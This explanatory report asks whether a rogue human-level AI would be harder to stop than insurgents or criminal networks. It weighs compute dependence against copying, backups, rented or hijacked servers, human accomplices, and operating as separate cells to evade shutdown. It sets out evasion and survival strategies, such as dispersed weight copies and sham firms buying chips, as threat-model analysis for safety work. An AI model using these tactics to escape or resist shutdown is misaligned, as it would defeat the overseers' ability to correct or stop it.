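# Would a Rogue Human-Level AI Be Harder to Stop than Insurgents or Criminal Networks?

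## What is being compared, and what "hard to stop" means

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that pursues its own ends outside the control of any person or organisation. This report considers a human-level AI, which can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do, and not much more. Much of the writing on rogue AI instead concerns superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. A human-level AI could not count on inventing a way to overcome an army, so it would have to hide, find money and help, and keep operating under pressure.

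Governments have long experience of trying to stop insurgent movements and criminal networks. An insurgent movement is an organised group that uses violence and political agitation to take power from a government or to break away from it. A criminal network is a looser set of people who cooperate over years to make money illegally, and who mostly want the state to leave them alone. Both are better comparisons than an industrial accident because they change their methods when their opponents change theirs, as a rogue AI would. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to stay where it is. He says pathogens and computer viruses come closer, though neither can plan.

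Unlike insurgents or criminals, a rogue AI runs on compute, meaning chips and the power and cooling they need. Its compute dependence means that it can act only while suitable hardware is running it, so people could try to stop it by shutting that hardware down. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, accepts that this would make things harder for hostile AIs but expects a large population of them to find some way of keeping their servers safe. Software, unlike people, can also be copied and stored. The question is whether compute dependence makes a rogue human-level AI easier to stop, on balance, than insurgents or criminals, or whether copying and storage more than make up for it.

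The comparison assumes only that the AI is misaligned, meaning that its objectives are not the ones its developers intended, and that it seeks power. Carlsmith loosely defines power as the type of thing, such as money or influence, that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. Whether AI systems would turn out this way is disputed and outside the scope of this report. Karnofsky also sets that question aside, but he supposes that the AIs coordinate with one another. The comparison here does not assume that copies of the AI will work together, or that it has unusual skill or a head start. The conclusions therefore concern how hard such an AI would be to stop if it existed, not how likely it is to exist.

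### Weights, instances and hosts

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training is the expensive process of adjusting these numbers until the model does useful work. The file then contains what the model has learned, but like any program stored on a disk, it does nothing until a computer runs it.

To run the model, a person or another program must load the file into the memory of suitable chips and give it an input. The chips combine the input with the weights through an enormous number of multiplications and additions, producing the output a small piece at a time. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. The output might be a sentence in an email or a command to another program. If other software carries out the commands and feeds the results back as new input, the model can work on a task for hours or days.

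An instance is one running copy of a model. Several instances can run from the same weights at once, in one building or on different continents. They diverge as they work because each receives different inputs. Switching off an instance doesn't change the file that holds the weights, and deleting that file from one machine doesn't remove copies on others. Anyone with both the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. For many models that is the developer, who keeps the weights private, but an open-weight model can be run by anyone with enough hardware because its developer has published the weights for download.

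The host is whoever owns or operates the hardware an AI runs on, knowingly or not. A company that rents out servers could unknowingly host a rogue AI, much as a landlord can unknowingly rent to a forger.

### What each of them needs

Here are the requirements for staying active, which is a good deal more than merely continuing to exist.

| | Insurgent movement | Criminal network | Rogue human-level AI |
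|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | Food, water, sleep and medical care | The same | Suitable chips, electricity and cooling |
| A place to be | Camps, safe houses, friendly villages | Homes and businesses in ordinary towns | Machines in somebody's building |
| Money | Levies, donations, foreign sponsors | Profits from its trade | Earnings or theft, unless it steals the compute itself |
| Making good its losses | Recruits, who need persuading and training | Recruits whom the members can trust | More hardware and a copy of the weights |
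| Contact with the world | Couriers, phones, meetings | The same | A network connection |
| Repair | Medicine, weapons, vehicles | Vehicles, premises, stock | Spare parts, and someone to fit them |
| What it must avoid | Death and capture | Arrest and loss of its assets | Switch-off, disconnection, deletion of the weights |

The constraints on a rogue AI and on insurgents overlap more than the contrast between chips and bodies suggests. Carlsmith lists money, secrecy and human labour alongside compute as things that could limit a power-seeking AI, and the first three also limit insurgents. He is describing systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, so the same constraints should limit a merely human-level AI even more.

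A rogue AI that relies on human labour takes on some of the same needs as a human group. Software can't replace a failed power supply or visit a bank in person, so it would need people to do these things. Carlsmith mentions payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways for an AI to get such help. These accomplices need food and sleep, and the police can arrest them. An AI on rented servers might avoid the problem for a while, since the data centre's own technicians would replace broken parts without knowing they were helping it.

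An AI's needs would make it easier to stop than humans in some ways and harder in others. Food and shelter exist wherever people live, and Carlsmith observes that the world's infrastructure suits humans above all. The specialised chips an AI needs are scarcer, and somebody usually owns them. But he also notes that an AI's conditions for survival might be very different from ours. A disease that empties a guerrilla camp, for example, would not affect a server. People also have to eat regularly to stay alive, while a copy of the AI's weights on an unplugged drive needs no upkeep. That copy cannot do anything while it is unplugged, so whether the AI has been stopped depends on what "stopping" means.

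### Surviving, staying active, gaining power

People who call an actor hard to stop may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the group or AI will survive somewhere. For a human group, this means that some committed members remain alive and free. For an AI, it means that at least one copy of the weights exists beyond its opponents' reach and could be run again, even if it isn't running now.

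A stronger claim is that the actor will stay active at some scale, meaning that the insurgents still mount attacks, the smugglers still move goods, or instances of the AI are still running and acting in the world. Anyone making this claim has to state the scale, since one instance is a very different problem from ten thousand.

The strongest meaning of "hard to stop" is that a rogue AI will gain enough resources and influence to impose its will on people who resist it.

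An actor can meet the weakest standard and fail the strongest. Suppose a single instance of a stolen model runs on a server rented under a false name. It pays the rent by translating instruction manuals, and it keeps a spare copy of its weights in a storage account abroad. Nobody is looking for it, and it might carry on for ten years. It has survived and is even active, but it does about as much work as one freelance translator and has about as much power.

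Opponents can eliminate a group, which means removing every surviving part of it, or suppress it, which means keeping it small and weak. A government that suppresses a movement without eliminating it has won by the standard of power but not by the standard of survival. Which standard matters more depends partly on what the group wanted. A smuggling ring that stays in business for thirty years has more or less achieved its aim, while insurgents who spend thirty years in the hills without taking a province have not. An AI that seeks power is like the insurgents in this respect, even if it operates more like the smugglers from day to day.

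Carlsmith uses the word "correction" for noticing an AI's bid for power and preventing the AI from getting what it seeks. Correction therefore depends on whether the AI gets power, which he stresses is much harder than seeking it, especially on a large scale. He also describes a case in which humans fail to eliminate an AI because it has made so many backup copies that they could destroy them all only by some drastic reset, such as shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. Elimination would still be physically possible, but it would cause more disruption than almost anyone would accept, and that is what "hard to stop" tends to mean in practice for human groups as well.

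### The dispute over "avoiding being deactivated"

A forecasting project shows how much the answer can depend on the standard. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. Eleven were "concerned" experts and eleven were "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. By the end, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%.

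*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring AI-risk skeptics and concerned participants closer together. The best one found was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being deactivated when operating "in the wild". For 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant, this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other. The median skeptic put the chance of a yes at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

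Under the rules, an AI avoids deactivation if it successfully resists attempts to shut it down outside a controlled environment, but each project that runs the tests decides what counts as success. A lenient tester might accept an AI that rents servers from several cloud companies, with a different means of payment at each, so that when one company closes an account, a copy elsewhere starts a replacement. A stricter tester might require it to break into secured private computing clusters and keep running there, spread across many machines. This is much harder for a large model that needs specialised hardware, and is the sort of job that would occupy a team of human engineers.

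Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may read a question like this differently depending on their existing views. Those who think AI is dangerous may picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while those who doubt the danger may picture a result that only technically meets the criteria. Their participants' comments support this. A skeptic identified as James objected that the abilities might be present only in a very weak form, and that the answer could be yes without any such AI existing in the wild. Wesley, a concerned participant, wrote that the effect of a yes on the forecast of catastrophe "varies massively" with what counts as resisting shutdown.

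So the gap between 1% and 25% reflects both what people expect of AI and what they took the words to mean. One person could consistently give a 25% chance to an AI that keeps spare copies with a few cloud companies and a 1% chance to an AI that outlasts a determined government. The AI's opponents are barely trying in the first case and trying as hard as they can in the second. Neither case requires the AI to gain any significant power. The criterion includes an ability to acquire resources but sets no amount, so a generous tester might pass the translator on its rented server. A claim that a rogue AI would be hard to stop should therefore specify both the standard it must meet and how hard its opponents are trying.

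### Whose machines it runs on

How much effort stopping takes also depends on the host, and there are three situations to keep apart.

The AI may still be running on its developer's machines. The developer controls the hardware and can end every instance on it without asking anyone's permission, but it first has to notice the problem. In Carlsmith's example of an easy correction, a laboratory notices that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Karnofsky imagines AIs that exploit security holes in a company's servers so that they appear from outside to be doing ordinary work for the company while they use the machines for their own purposes. An AI in this position is more like an embezzler than a guerrilla, since an employer can remove an embezzler quickly once it finds out.

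Or the AI may have obtained its own hardware by renting servers with money it has earned or stolen, having human allies sign the contracts, or breaking into other people's computers. Karnofsky says that property in the allies' names would officially be human property, making the danger very hard for the authorities to detect. Carlsmith's example of a difficult correction is an AI that has hacked into an unknown number of computers and copied itself onto them. No single owner could then switch off every copy, so somebody would have to find the host computers one by one. Most of their owners, though, would not know they were hosting the AI, and would presumably cooperate once they found out. The AI would be in a similar position to a criminal network, whose members live in ordinary flats and use ordinary banks.

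Finally, a government, a company or an armed group may act as a willing host, knowingly sheltering the AI and refusing to give it up. Insurgents have the same advantage when they have a sanctuary, meaning territory or protection that puts them out of their opponents' reach. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might strike a deal with a government, or build up an "AI headquarters" with enough weapons and human allies that others would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate today to attack many fairly small countries. Opponents who find the hardware would still have to put pressure on the host, which can mean sanctions, sabotage or war. But a host that can cut the power whenever it likes has some control over the AI, and an AI that simply follows its host's orders is the host's weapon, not a rogue. The comparison therefore includes willing hosts only when they shelter an AI that they do not direct.

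People who say anyone could just unplug a rogue AI usually seem to have the developer's servers in mind, while people who say nobody could find every copy are thinking of rented or hijacked machines. One AI could be in both places. If its instances run in the developer's data centre and a spare copy of the weights is stored in a rented account, shutting down the data centre stops everything the AI is doing but does not eliminate it.

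## The case that dependence on hardware makes AI easier to stop

The argument that dependence on compute is a weakness starts with which supplies a government can cut off. Food and shelter are cheap and available everywhere, and a grocer can't tell which customers are buying for guerrillas. A government can ration food across a district, but it can't starve the suspects without also restricting every other family there.

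Chips that can run a capable model are expensive and come from a few manufacturers. Most people will never buy or rent the kind used in data centres, so a government could make every seller and data centre check who its customers are without most of the population noticing. A rogue AI's opponents could therefore withhold the chips it depends on without withholding them from everybody. Restrictions would be harder to target at the cheaper end of the market, since smaller models run on graphics cards that shops sell to video game players.

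### Life at the fringes

AI safety researchers have debated this mostly in terms of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), an AI's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adjust to obstacles without human help. In the simplest case, the AI opens an account with a cloud company, pays for a server, installs its weights there and starts a new instance. The argument is that even if a rogue AI in roughly the human range could do all this, it would achieve very little. Steps 1 to 3 below address whether it could stay active under pressure (survival), and steps 4 and 5 address whether it would stay capable enough, compared with everyone else's AI, to have any prospect of power (relevance).

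1. A rogue AI would live at the fringes of society, getting its compute by deception, through accomplices or by theft.
2. It would be under constant attack. People would keep trying to find it and shut it down, and it would have to spend time and compute on fending them off.
3. Growth would expose it. Once it was spending serious money, it would have to fool the police and everyone it did business with.
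4. It would have to keep improving as fast as the leading AI laboratories, or their models would leave it behind.
5. It would have to do so with far less compute than those laboratories have.

A rogue human-level AI could stay small enough to hide or grow large enough to matter, but not both, and in either case AI laboratories would develop more capable systems. A superintelligence might manage to hide, grow and keep up with the laboratories. Proponents of this argument tend to worry more about AIs that humans deliberately deploy inside important institutions.

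Living at the fringes wouldn't necessarily stop a rogue AI, since plenty of criminals do it for a whole career. It may even suit software, because customers generally don't have to turn up in person to rent server time, and an AI could impersonate one, as Karnofsky notes in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. The better argument for this side is that buying compute would be easier to police than stealing money. Police have never managed to stop online fraud, and they probably couldn't stop a rogue AI from committing it. But fraud has millions of potential victims, while large amounts of compute come from far fewer sellers, and a rule about checking customers could bind all the legal ones. Gedeon, who takes the threat from ARA seriously, thinks that identity checks at every compute provider could be quite feasible already and would slow a rogue AI's first steps "a lot". Those checks are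 far from universal, and some firms have rented out high-end machines without asking for identification. So the fringe described in step 1 is more something governments could create than something that already exists.

Tests give step 2 some support. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the AI agents then at work inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. METR expected robustness to grow as capabilities advanced, so the finding may already be too reassuring for the models of late 2026. Still, setting up a deployment takes different skills from keeping it running while a security team and the police are looking for it. A decent software engineer could rent a server and install a model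 on it, and an AI could pass many tests of ARA without being any good at surviving a search.

Step 2 also assumes that someone is attacking the AI. People won't look for a rogue AI they haven't noticed, and a cloud company that closes an account over an unpaid bill isn't looking for one.

### More labour, more exposure

Those who worry about ARA reply to step 3 that a rogue AI would have an enormous supply of skilled labour, which no insurgency has ever had. It could set thousands of instances to work on keeping itself hidden.

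But the AI's labour has to run on hardware. When an insurgent movement takes on a thousand recruits, most of them already have homes, and their households buy about as much food as before, so the country's consumption doesn't reveal them. A thousand more instances of an AI need chip time that somebody has to supply, and the AI has to pay for it unless it steals it. An operation that spent millions on compute would in effect be a large criminal organisation, with suppliers, bank accounts and accomplices, any of which could expose it. On this argument, the AI's great advantage in labour works against it, because every instance it adds leaves more evidence to find.

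Human groups also become more exposed as they grow. Any recruit could become an informer, which is one reason criminal networks keep their circles small. An AI instance lacks the personal ties that might lead a human recruit to inform. One machine can also run many instances at once, so a rogue AI's workforce could grow much faster than the number of places where it can be found. How much faster depends on how much hardware a human-level model needs. Step 3 correctly concludes that there is a limit on size but doesn't specify it, and a limit of ten instances would be very different from a limit of a million.

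### Keeping pace with the laboratories

Steps 4 and 5 belong together. Suppose a rogue AI had one per cent of a leading laboratory's compute and used it equally well. An experiment that occupied all the laboratory's machines for a day would take the rogue AI a hundred days. Even if a model were stolen on the day of its release, far more copies of it would be working for legitimate customers, and some of those copies would be guarding computer systems. Within months, the stolen model would also face newer models.

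Hiding until the moment is right doesn't solve this problem for a rogue AI. A reader commenting on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argued that an AI couldn't safely wait for a decade, because humans would build many other AIs in the meantime and one of those would probably defeat it. An insurgent who hides for ten years still has much the same abilities as other people, whereas an AI that hides that long would be outdated compared with newer systems.

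However, an AI that only seeks to keep running, or to make money from extortion, might not need to keep pace with better models. It would only have to be good at breaking in, copying itself and avoiding detection. How good it has to be depends on the defenders, because a method of breaking in stops working once defenders with a better model find the security hole and close it. Well-run organisations will do this, but others leave known holes open for years, and a mediocre attacker will go on finding hosts among them.

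A rogue AI also doesn't have to make all its own improvements, because it can download better open-weight models and more efficient methods of running them when others publish them. A newer model wouldn't necessarily share the rogue AI's objectives, but the rogue AI could use it as a tool. Downloading these improvements might keep the rogue AI from falling further behind the best laboratories, though it wouldn't be enough to overtake them.

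Governments might also slow the leading laboratories down, perhaps out of fear of AI, and the gap would then stop widening. People who make the case from compute dependence answer that a world able to pause its laboratories could also throttle rogue AIs. That inference seems hasty, because governments know where to find the handful of companies that run the laboratories but would not know where, or in how many places, a rogue AI that had escaped its developer was running. A general slowdown would presumably come with tighter control of chips, which would help, but the slowdown could succeed even if the chip controls leaked.

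So steps 4 and 5 are strong against an AI that seeks power and fairly weak against one that only persists. They also rely on other people's AI continuing to improve, which is separate from compute dependence.

### Earning the rent

A rogue AI that rents its hardware has to pay for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that hold and spend their own money, gives the condition under which such an agent can fund itself:

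$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The right side lists, in order, the costs of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying cryptocurrency transaction fees, and repeating failed work. An agent that earns more than the total can spend the surplus on a second server, then use the surplus from both to add more. It will shrink if it earns less, unless somebody or something subsidises it.

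One economic argument holds that the surplus would soon vanish. Legitimate companies can run the same kind of AI, and they would probably start earlier. As long as the AI's work sells for more than the compute costs, companies can profit by renting more compute and selling more work, and before long the AI itself would be setting up the new servers. This competition drives the price of the work down and the price of compute up until the two roughly meet. The rogue AI has to sell in the same market, so it would have little left after paying for compute.

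Having higher costs than its competitors might put a rogue AI out of business. Losing its profit would not be enough, because a business that breaks even can carry on indefinitely. Suppose a job sells for 100 and the compute for it costs a legitimate firm 95. The rogue AI pays more for the same compute because it gets no bulk discount, may need an accomplice to rent on its behalf, and loses any prepaid rent when a provider closes one of its accounts. If this adds 15 to its costs, the AI loses 10 on every job.

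The figures are invented, and the real balance could favor the AI. Legitimate firms pay taxes and wages. Developers also have to recover their training costs, and if their prices include those costs, an AI running on stolen weights could undercut them. It could also take work that honest firms refuse, although human criminals with AI tools would compete for it.

The AI could also steal compute instead of renting it, which would remove its largest expenses. But hardware that can run strong models is valuable, so an owner who could have sold the missing hours has a reason to investigate. If the AI took only one per cent of a data centre's capacity, it might go unnoticed for a long time. That would keep it small relative to the data centre, though it would still have a thousand chips if the data centre had a hundred thousand.

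The argument from competition also depends on legitimate AI being widely used. Karnofsky considers a case in which people cautiously restrict human-level AI to a tiny part of the world's compute. A rogue AI would then have little competition for server space, and anyone able to rent a large amount of it could run a great many AIs. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of this world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A government that restricted ordinary AI for fear of rogue AI, but left hardware on open sale, could make it easier for a rogue AI to support itself.

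A rogue AI would probably earn little from honest work because of competition. But a small income is enough to keep one instance running, and crime might pay better.

Money would also protect an AI less than it protects a person. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that as long as an agent is tied to one host or one account, shutting down that instance can disable it, however much money it has. A fugitive who loses his flat can spend his savings on another, but an AI that has been shut down can't use its money unless it has something already running elsewhere or someone willing to restart it.

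### Chips, spare parts and electricity

Hardware wears out, and a rogue AI cannot make more of it. People run the factories that make the parts and maintain the grid that supplies the power.

In the comments under *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, two readers disagreed about how much AI's dependence on hardware matters. One argued that AIs would gain nothing by defeating humanity if the power stations then failed and shut the AIs down. This reader estimated that they would need at least many thousands of humanoid robots to run power stations, drive trucks, gather materials and keep a robot factory going. The other replied that if AIs needed thirty years before they could manufacture chips, they could get by until then on existing chips, scrap metal and salvaged parts.

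The number of chips still working after thirty years, a period chosen as an example, depends heavily on the annual failure rate, which neither reader gave. If 5% of the surviving chips failed each year, about a fifth of the original stock would still work after thirty years. At 10% a year, only about 4% would. Either might be plenty for a modest number of AIs that had inherited every chip in the world. But the chips would also need electricity, which somebody has to generate all the time, and on that point the first reader seems to have the stronger argument.

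Both were imagining a world in which humanity had already lost. A rogue human-level AI in hiding is much better placed, because it operates among people who maintain the grid and manufacture chips for their own reasons. If it rents a server, the provider handles repairs. And a government cannot practically cut off a city's electricity to stop one customer. The need for upkeep is therefore a weak argument that such an AI could not survive. It matters more for an AI that owns its machines, which might otherwise buy its chips once and never deal with a seller again. Each time a part fails, the AI or an accomplice has to return to the market, where somebody may be checking.

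The need to maintain hardware limits an AI much more if it seeks power. Insurgents who ruin a country's economy can still live by farming, but an AI that did so would lose the supply of electricity and spare parts that keeps it running. Until it had some replacement for human labour, it would need most people to keep going to work.

### How much the other side concedes

People who expect a rogue AI to be hard to eliminate accept much of this argument. Karnofsky allows that if everyone could see that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could drastically reduce the AIs' numbers by attacking or shutting down the few areas that hold most of the servers. Gedeon can imagine many scenarios in which a self-replicating AI becomes endemic and then stagnates.

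The most important concession in the more careful version of the opposing view is that the world could probably deny rogue AIs most of the supply of advanced chips. Its proponents don't claim that rogue AIs could hold even one in twenty of the world's advanced chips, or as many as a well-funded company. They also accept that the AIs' position would get worse over time, as governments and manufacturers took more care over who received each new and better generation of hardware.

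It disputes that being able to cut off most of an AI's hardware means being able to cut off all of it. Many chips are already in private hands, and nobody keeps track of them. An AI could pay people to buy graphics cards in shops, or to set up a sham company that orders better ones. If most countries tightened their rules, one or two might keep theirs loose to attract business. Even a little hardware that escaped control would be enough to keep an AI running in some form, and a small share of a very large stock may be a lot of hardware.

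If that is right, dependence on compute gives good reason to think authorities could suppress a rogue AI but little reason to think they could eliminate it. Even the claim about suppression rests mainly on step 3, that an AI cannot grow without exposing itself. A rogue AI with a rich source of income would still have to buy hardware, which somebody might notice. One that faced no competition from improving laboratories would still be small. But if it could keep adding compute for years because nobody noticed or nobody acted, it could use the extra compute for research and earning money, which would reduce its disadvantages in both money and pace.

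## The case that copying and backups make AI harder to stop

A guerrilla movement needs years to replace an experienced commander, while a rogue AI needs only a free machine and a copy of the weights to replace a lost instance. Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that artificial systems are much easier to duplicate than brains and, unlike brains, don't have to keep their own blueprints inside themselves. A person's death destroys whatever that person knew and had not written down or taught to somebody, but wrecking the machine that runs an AI destroys only what that instance had learned since it started and had not recorded elsewhere.

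Writers who start from this fact reach conclusions that vary widely in strength. The strongest is that AIs with ordinary human abilities could defeat everyone on Earth. Others say only that nobody could get rid of such an AI once it had escaped, or that the last copy might be hard to remove.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky makes the boldest claim, that even human-level AIs would threaten civilisation because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources.

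He argues that training an AI takes far more compute than running it, just as Microsoft spent a fortune developing Windows, but a household can run it on one cheap computer. A company that has just trained the first human-level AI therefore already has the hardware to run an enormous number of copies.

To estimate how many, he adapts figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute such an AI would need. He supposes that it arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 arithmetical operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. If the developer spent the same amount of compute on running copies, it would get

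$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{operations}}{10^{14}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

of work. That is enough for 300 million copies to run for a year each. Karnofsky compares this population with the staff of Intel or Google, which it would exceed more than a thousand times over, and with the world's working-age population, of which it would be 5 to 10%.

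The result is far smaller for a training run of a size that companies have actually carried out. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, was about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 2,000 times less than Karnofsky assumed. Dividing as before gives 5 × 10^12 seconds, or about 160,000 copy-years. A run ten times larger would give 1.6 million. Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run a copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using her estimate would cut the 160,000 to 16,000.

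An instance can run for almost 8,800 hours a year, while a full-time employee works perhaps 2,000. If an instance works at a human pace, 160,000 copy-years come to about 700,000 years of full-time human work. The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. Hardware that finished training in three months could run about 640,000.

The gap between 300 million and 160,000 copies still matters, because Karnofsky's conclusion depends on the size of the AI population. He says that a hostile population with human-like skills, about as large as humanity or larger, would be a problem for the whole of civilisation. That seems right, but 160,000 copies would only match the workforce of a large company. Karnofsky expects the AIs to multiply into the billions by earning money to rent more hardware and finding ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. To match a working-age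 population of 5 billion, 300 million copies would have to double about four times, and 160,000 about fifteen times. Unless the software became more efficient, fifteen doublings would take some 30,000 times as much hardware, which somebody would have to manufacture, install and supply with electricity. People may eventually build on that scale because AI is profitable, but a rogue AI could hardly do it in secret.

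Both figures also describe what the developer could run on its own machines, whereas an escaped AI would start with whatever computing power it could rent or steal. One per cent of the developer's compute would support 3 million copies for a year on Karnofsky's assumptions, and 1,600 on the 2025 figure.

### Pulling the plug

Karnofsky accepts that people could unplug servers, but he expects a large population of AIs to protect some of them. He thinks even a modest amount of protected property could house a huge number of AIs, which would keep earning money, recruiting allies and breaking into other computers.

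He asks readers to imagine a huge and rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. The analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks that something without a body can't be dangerous, but a poor one to the objection that we could unplug the AIs. People on another planet would have food and power that we couldn't cut off, whereas these AIs would run in our data centres on our electricity.

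Karnofsky also compares the AIs to a population on the verge of civil war. Would-be rebels mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks, then start fighting quickly once they see a chance to act together. So he expects some warning signs of an AI revolt but doubts that people could count on stopping it in time. The comparison is fair about warning signs, but unlike rebels, who can support themselves while they wait, AIs on a company's servers last only as long as the company keeps running that model. The company might replace it simply because a better one came out.

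Karnofsky's answer is also much stronger if AIs everywhere take the same side. Some people expect the AIs of many companies and governments to keep one another in check. He replies that if the AIs are willing to coordinate against us, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. That is true if the AI guarding a bank's network would rather help the AI attacking it. If it wouldn't, a rogue AI that escaped from one developer would have to contend with everyone else's AIs as well as with people, and the total number of AIs in the world would be a poor guide to its chances.

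Without that assumption, his argument no longer shows that AIs could defeat humanity, but it still gives a reason to think they could survive. A rogue AI could keep running on a small part of the world's hardware, and its opponents would have to find every machine it was using.

### Past the point of no return

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie takes the argument about survival much further in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024). He thinks that once an AI can replicate and fully adapt outside human control, the world is past the point of no return.

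By then, he argues, the original model would be on file-sharing networks, and nobody could delete it from all of them. Governments could shut down the internet, but the world's logistics depend on it, so cities would eventually starve. Even after a shutdown, people could restart the model from their own copies, or the AI could lie dormant on local computers, and one surviving copy would be enough for it to spread again.

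Vermeer, who assessed extreme responses to a rogue AI for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that shutting down the internet could hamper the AI's spread and coordination, but would face formidable technical barriers and severely disrupt essential services. It probably wouldn't be fully effective, because the internet has so much redundancy. He also considered detonating a nuclear weapon high above the ground so that its electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics below. The effect on the AI would be highly uncertain, since some equipment is shielded, and the attack could lead to nuclear escalation.

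Opponents would need such measures only if they insisted on destroying every copy. Carlsmith describes a similar case, in which an AI has too many backups to destroy, but he draws a milder conclusion than Segerie because he treats whether the AI survives and whether it gains power as separate questions.

Segerie argues that if people can't kill an AI, competition will drive a form of natural selection that favours versions that are more capable and better at preserving themselves, eventually pushing it towards a full takeover. He puts the chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60%.

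That figure applies to an AI that has already reached "full adaptation", which for Segerie includes the ability to hide successfully and resist shutdown. Such an AI is hard to shut down more or less by definition, so the estimate doesn't help determine whether a human-level AI could resist shutdown. Segerie expects early versions to be "very dumb" and thinks people could stop them if they disrupted society too much.

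The argument from selection also has a gap. Selection works only on copies that differ and pass on their differences, so exact copies of a file can't evolve until the AI or somebody else changes some of them. Segerie suggests that an AI might retrain itself slightly to avoid recognition, which would provide some variety. But many species that could mutate and spread have died out anyway. Selection also might not favour ambition. If people shut down the copies they notice, the ones that last will tend to be those that use little hardware and cause little trouble.

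The world might never again be free of copies of the AI, but that is much less serious than losing control to it. Cities have never got rid of their rats, for example, but people still control the cities. Segerie partly accepts this distinction. He thinks an AI that stopped improving would still do harm, like a virus that never goes away, but he doesn't expect the first AIs of this kind to kill everyone.

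### Splitting into cells

The explicit comparison with insurgents comes from the discussion under Segerie's post. Hjalmar Wijk, who works on threat models and risk assessment at METR, argues on the forum page *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies* that shutting down every rogue AI operation might be quite tough.

Wijk assumes that the AI has money, but says it would still have to obtain hardware, keep it working and evade the people trying to find it. It might manage this by operating as dozens or hundreds of separate "cells", each with enough labour to work out its own security. He points out that insurgent groups and hacker networks seem very difficult to eliminate completely, even when their opponents devote enormous resources to it, and thinks an AI organised this way could plausibly survive too. In his view, many parts of the plan would be challenging, but none would require superhuman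 ability.

Wijk claims only that roughly human-level rogue AIs, in a world like that of 2024, might be difficult to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort. He concedes that the world could deny them most of the supply of chips. He also doesn't think the skills needed to survive would be enough for a takeover or even significant damage. Either would probably take further abilities, many more resources or a place in key parts of the military. And he doesn't think safety researchers should concentrate on the danger of fairly stupid AIs copying themselves until they cause a disaster.

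Wijk also concluded, in the other side's favour, that if tests showed an AI couldn't do the security work needed to avoid shutdown, that would be fairly strong evidence that it posed no threat. Another participant objected that such an AI could still do serious harm from inside the laboratory that built it. Wijk agreed that his claim was too broad and restricted it to rogue AIs operating independently.

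The argument about cells depends heavily on how separate they are. Suppose an AI has 50 cells and the authorities have a 90% chance of finding any given cell within a year. If the fate of each cell has nothing to do with the fate of the others, the chance of finding all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But there may also be a common-mode failure, a single weakness or discovery that brings down every cell at once. With *c* as the chance of such a failure, *p* as the chance of finding any one cell otherwise, and *N* as the number of cells, the chance of eliminating them all is

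$$P = c + (1 - c)\,p^{N}$$

If *c* is 20%, the authorities' chance of complete success rises from 0.5% to just over 20%. Adding cells then hardly helps the AI, because even with 500 the chance would still be 20%. These figures are invented and leave out any new cells that the survivors set up during the year, but they show that the number of cells may matter less than whether one discovery can expose them all.

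An AI may be worse off than insurgents in one respect, because cells running from the same weights may solve a problem in the same way and leave the same traces, while insurgents have different habits and make different mistakes. Investigators could also get a copy of the weights, from the developer or from a captured machine, then put the AI in the position of a fugitive a thousand times and see where it tends to hide. No army has been able to do that with an enemy commander. Wijk anticipates part of the problem by stipulating that the cells work out security measures that don't resemble one another. They might manage this by using different models for different jobs, or because their circumstances differ. But it would take deliberate effort, while human groups get some of this variety without trying.

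Separation also uses up labour. If an AI with 1,600 instances split into 100 cells, each cell would have 16. Some would have to earn the rent and the rest handle security, without much help from other cells, because investigators could follow any message from one cell to another.

### From insurgents to software

Insurgents might be hard to eliminate for reasons that don't apply to an AI, in which case Wijk's comparison wouldn't support his conclusion.

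Insurgents look like everyone around them, so their opponents can't easily attack them without harming other people. An AI on rented servers would have much of the same protection, since it would be one customer among thousands. But insurgents often also need neighbours who know who they are and keep quiet, out of sympathy or fear. A cloud company that discovered a rogue AI on its machines would usually have little reason to protect it. Human accomplices might keep quiet for money, although the police could offer them money too, or a shorter sentence.

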